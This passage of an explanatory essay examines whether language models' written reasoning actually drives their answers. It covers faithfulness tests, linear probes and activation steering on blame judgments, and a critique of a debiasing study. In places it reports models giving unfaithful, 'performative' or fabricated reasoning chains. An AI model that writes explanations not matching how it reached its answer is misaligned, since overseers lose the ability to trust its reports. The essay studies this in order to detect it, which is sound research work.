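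Which one determines the answer seems to depend on the task and the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that written reasoning influences answers more when a problem takes a lot of computation, and more in models tuned for reasoning. Larger models without that tuning tend to answer without relying on the reasoning they write. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews similar findings. Reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, which one group of researchers calls "performative" reasoning.

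By this standard, much of what a model writes about the accountant may be performative. A capable model can recognize in a single pass that a threat makes her signature weaker evidence, but working out how much weaker takes several steps, as in the earlier calculation. A prompt that asks how many honest accountants would have signed, and then has the model calculate with its answer, is therefore more likely than "weigh the circumstances" to produce reasoning that affects the conclusion. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it fits a 2023 finding by Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, that faithfulness depends on how a prompt elicits the reasoning.

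If a researcher edits a model's reasoning about a story from "her manager threatened her" to "nobody threatened her", the new sentence contradicts the story, and a model that ignores it may just be following the story. A better edit changes something the story leaves open. Suppose the model has written that about 60 of 100 honest accountants would sign under this threat. Changing 60 to 10 doesn't contradict the story, and in the earlier calculation it would raise the probability that she would mislead for gain from 27% to 69%. If the model's rating hardly moved after this edit, its written estimate of how honest people behave wasn't determining the rating.

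Another method changes the question instead of the reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which the researcher alters the factors the model wrote were decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The free and threatened versions of the accountant's story already allow this check. If a model writes that the threat was decisive but gives her 60 in both versions, its explanation is unfaithful, and a researcher can establish that without looking inside the model.

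Anthropic's alignment researchers use a similar mix of evidence to judge why an AI model did something harmful. They look at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. They also read its reasoning transcript, but treat it cautiously.

A model can pass all of these tests and its written reasoning can still be misleading. Its paragraph about the threat might really lower the rating, while the user's remark about her greed, which the paragraph omits, raises it again. Finding influences that the text omits may require looking inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, and only the trace revealed this.

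### Reading the factors inside the model

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

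Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples with known labels, then test it on new ones.

Yu and colleagues studied five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model read a story, reasoned step by step, and rated someone's responsibility or blame. The researchers used probes on the model's internal activity just before it wrote its verdict, looking for the five factors in their checklist: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation.

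For the invented stories, they trained each probe on seven kinds of event and tested it on an eighth, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing a familiar plot. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on people who have the factor and on people who lack it, so guessing would score 50%. In the three largest models, the probes for intention and obligation scored nearly 90%. The probes for foreknowledge were less accurate, and the results for voluntariness and controllability varied more between models.

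Part of this success could come from vocabulary, because stories about orders use words like "ordered". To test this, Yu and colleagues trained another classifier on the words of each story alone. The probes beat this classifier at most layers of the three largest models, but not reliably in the two smallest, where they may have found little beyond the story's wording.

They also trained probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Averaged over models, factors and layers, these probes scored 73.8%, compared with 71.1% at the verdict. Much of the information about the five factors was therefore available by the end of the prompt, and writing the reasoning did not generally make it easier to read. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, in which voluntariness, foreknowledge and controllability were all easier to read after the reasoning.

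The probes looked for the factors, not for a verdict of "high" or "low", so they don't show that the models had already reached an answer. A model can represent that someone acted under orders before it determines how much the orders excuse. The result may still help explain why naming the five factors in a prompt did no better than plain reasoning. If a model already represents that the soldier was following orders, a reminder to consider voluntariness adds little. But a score of 73.8% is well short of perfect, so the models may also have missed some constraints altogether.

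Voluntariness is the factor closest to a situational constraint, because it marks whether someone acted freely or under coercion, authority or pressure. But the experiment is least informative about the accountant on this factor. In the invented stories, a person's role determines voluntariness, so it never varies on its own. A probe could do well by detecting that someone takes orders, even if the model didn't represent how hard the orders were to refuse. The factor also has only two values, so an instruction from a superior and a threat of dismissal can get the same label. The probes therefore don't measure the strength of the threat, which the accountant's case depends on.

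### Steering the verdict

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To see whether the factors affected the verdicts, Yu and colleagues turned to steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity and seeing how the answer changes. They did this in four steps:

1. They took the direction that a probe had learned for one factor and removed the part it shared with the probes for the other factors.
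2. They added or subtracted a fixed amount of that direction just before the model wrote its verdict.
3. They had the model choose one of the four labels, from "no" to "high".
4. They compared the result with the original verdict, with the effect of a random direction of the same size, and with the effect of a direction from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

People blame someone more for a free act, so adding voluntariness should make the verdict harsher and subtracting it should make it milder. Yu and colleagues tried both on each question unless the verdict was already at one end of the scale. A question counted as a success only if the verdict moved in the expected direction every time, and no change counted as a failure. To pass at a given layer, a factor had to succeed on significantly more than half of the questions in all three comparisons.

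| Factor | How well the probes read it | Did steering move the verdicts as expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Close to 90% in the three largest models | Yes, in all five models and for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
| Obligation | Close to 90% in the three largest models | Yes, with the same consistency as intention |
| Foreknowledge | Less well, above all in the two smallest models | For both questions in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
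| Voluntariness | Varied between models | In all five models, but only at some middle layers |
| Controllability | Varied between models | At isolated layers, with the fewest passes |

Steering worked best about 60% of the way through the layers, where 33 of 50 combinations of model, question and factor passed. Intention and obligation passed in all 20 of their combinations, while the other three factors passed in only 13 of 30. A model could fail this test and still use the factor, because it may store the information in a form that a single direction can't capture, or the steering may have been too weak.

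Intention in this benchmark covers only whether the act was deliberate, so steering it changes how responsible the model rates a person but doesn't show what motive the model attributes to them.

The edit to the model's internal activity comes after the model has finished reasoning, so the written reasoning is identical in the steered and unsteered runs, but the verdict still changes. The written reasoning therefore doesn't determine the verdict by itself, and internal activity after the reasoning ends also matters. Because this change was induced artificially, we can't infer from it how often a model's verdict departs from its reasoning when nobody interferes.

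Yu and colleagues also steered the models at the end of the prompt, then let them write their reasoning and verdict as usual. Some verdicts still shifted as expected, mostly in the Llama models, but the results were inconsistent. This early edit could work by changing what the model writes, or later computations could use the edited activity directly, regardless of the text. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the early edit but inserting the unedited model's reasoning. If the verdict still shifted, the effect wouldn't depend on changes to the written reasoning.

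### When a probe detects the prompt

Huang and colleagues used probes and steering on a much wider range of cognitive biases in two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The steering results cover whole families of biases, so they aren't evidence about motives in particular.

Huang and colleagues' most useful finding for anyone studying debiasing prompts is a mistake they caught in their own work. They first trained probes to distinguish biased prompts from prompts that began with a debiasing instruction, such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. The probes were more than 99% accurate, but they were just as accurate at the earliest layers, where a model has processed little beyond the words themselves. At the best layer, they scored 100% on each of the 30 judgment biases. The researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction rather than the bias.

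Huang and colleagues then added guidance with the same structure to both prompts. For the judgment tasks, one passage stated that mental shortcuts "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and the other that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". The probes still averaged 97.8%, and the researchers take this as evidence that they had now found the biases themselves.

That conclusion goes too far. The two passages still differ in wording, and the probes had to predict which passage the prompt contained, not whether the model's answer was biased. A probe could therefore score 100% by recognizing the passage. Their own warning sign, high accuracy from the earliest layers, is also still present. The judgment probes averaged 99.82% over 80 layers, so every layer must have scored above 85%.

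The steering result has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues subtracted the "bias direction" from the models' activity and report that the share of biased answers (the bias score) fell by 26% to 32% at the best settings. As a check, they steered with 100 random directions at one fixed strength. The table shows how much the bias score changed.

| Family of biases | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random directions | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random directions |
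|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between learned and random directions is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three of them. Huang and colleagues accept that this fits a general disturbance of the model, but they also state that the learned directions "consistently" did better, which the table doesn't support. The 26% to 32% drop in the score is real, but it can't be credited to the removal of a bias.

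Stronger steering also damaged the models' other abilities. Llama kept its abilities at a steering strength of 0.1, but that lowered its bias score by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, and in a preliminary test, a strength of 0.5 was enough to cut accuracy on simple factual questions from 100% to 6.7%. Qwen, which needed stronger steering against judgment biases, lost an average of 19 percentage points across 25 benchmarks. A model this impaired may give fewer biased answers because fewer of its answers make sense.

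The steering experiments on blame are better evidence, because Yu and colleagues counted a factor as passing only if its direction beat random ones.

### The experiment that nobody has run

Yu and colleagues studied internal activity only with step-by-step prompts, not with the checklist or a prompt about circumstances, so their results can't show what a debiasing prompt changes inside a model. No published study appears to have compared a model's internal activity with and without such a prompt and linked the differences to changes in how it rates motives.

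The materials for that experiment already exist in outline. A researcher could train a probe on many pairs of free and threatened stories, all under a neutral prompt, to detect whether the person acted under a constraint they knew about. The training set should include stories like the one with the unopened letter, labeled as unconstrained, because otherwise the probe might learn only to detect the word "threat".

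The researcher would then stop training the probe, apply it to new stories under the neutral, debiasing and reversed prompts, and collect ratings for the same stories. A debiasing prompt that mentions circumstances could raise the probe's reading for every story, a problem Huang and colleagues ran into. To avoid this, the researcher should compare the gaps in readings between free and threatened stories, as with the ratings.

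If the gaps in readings and ratings both widened in the same stories, the prompt probably helped the model register the constraint. If the readings already separated the stories well and only the ratings changed, the prompt probably made the model give the constraint more weight. If the readings improved but the ratings did not change, the model would resemble the students in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment who remembered the embarrassing topics but didn't allow for them. If only the explanations changed, the prompt would have affected only the wording, as far as this probe could detect.

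Testing the same prompt before and after the story would provide a further clue and take very little effort. The models in these studies process text in order, so a prompt that follows the story can't alter the internal activity at the story's own words. If it changes the rating, it must do so by affecting what the model does with the story afterwards. A prompt that comes first can also change how the model processes the story itself.

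Even a close match between readings and ratings would only be a correlation. To test for a cause, the researcher could keep the debiasing prompt and use steering to reduce the gap in readings to its size under the neutral prompt. If the gap in ratings shrank to match, and random directions of the same size had no such effect, the prompt probably affected the ratings through the model's information about the constraint. If the ratings didn't change, the prompt affected them some other way, perhaps by making the model more lenient whenever a story mentions pressure.

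The probe should also measure how strong a constraint is, which the voluntariness label leaves out. The stories could range from a polite request to a threat of violence, and a separate group of people could estimate how many honest employees would give in to each. A model might distinguish the accountant's threat from no threat but fail to distinguish a threat that 30% of honest people would give in to from one that 90% would.
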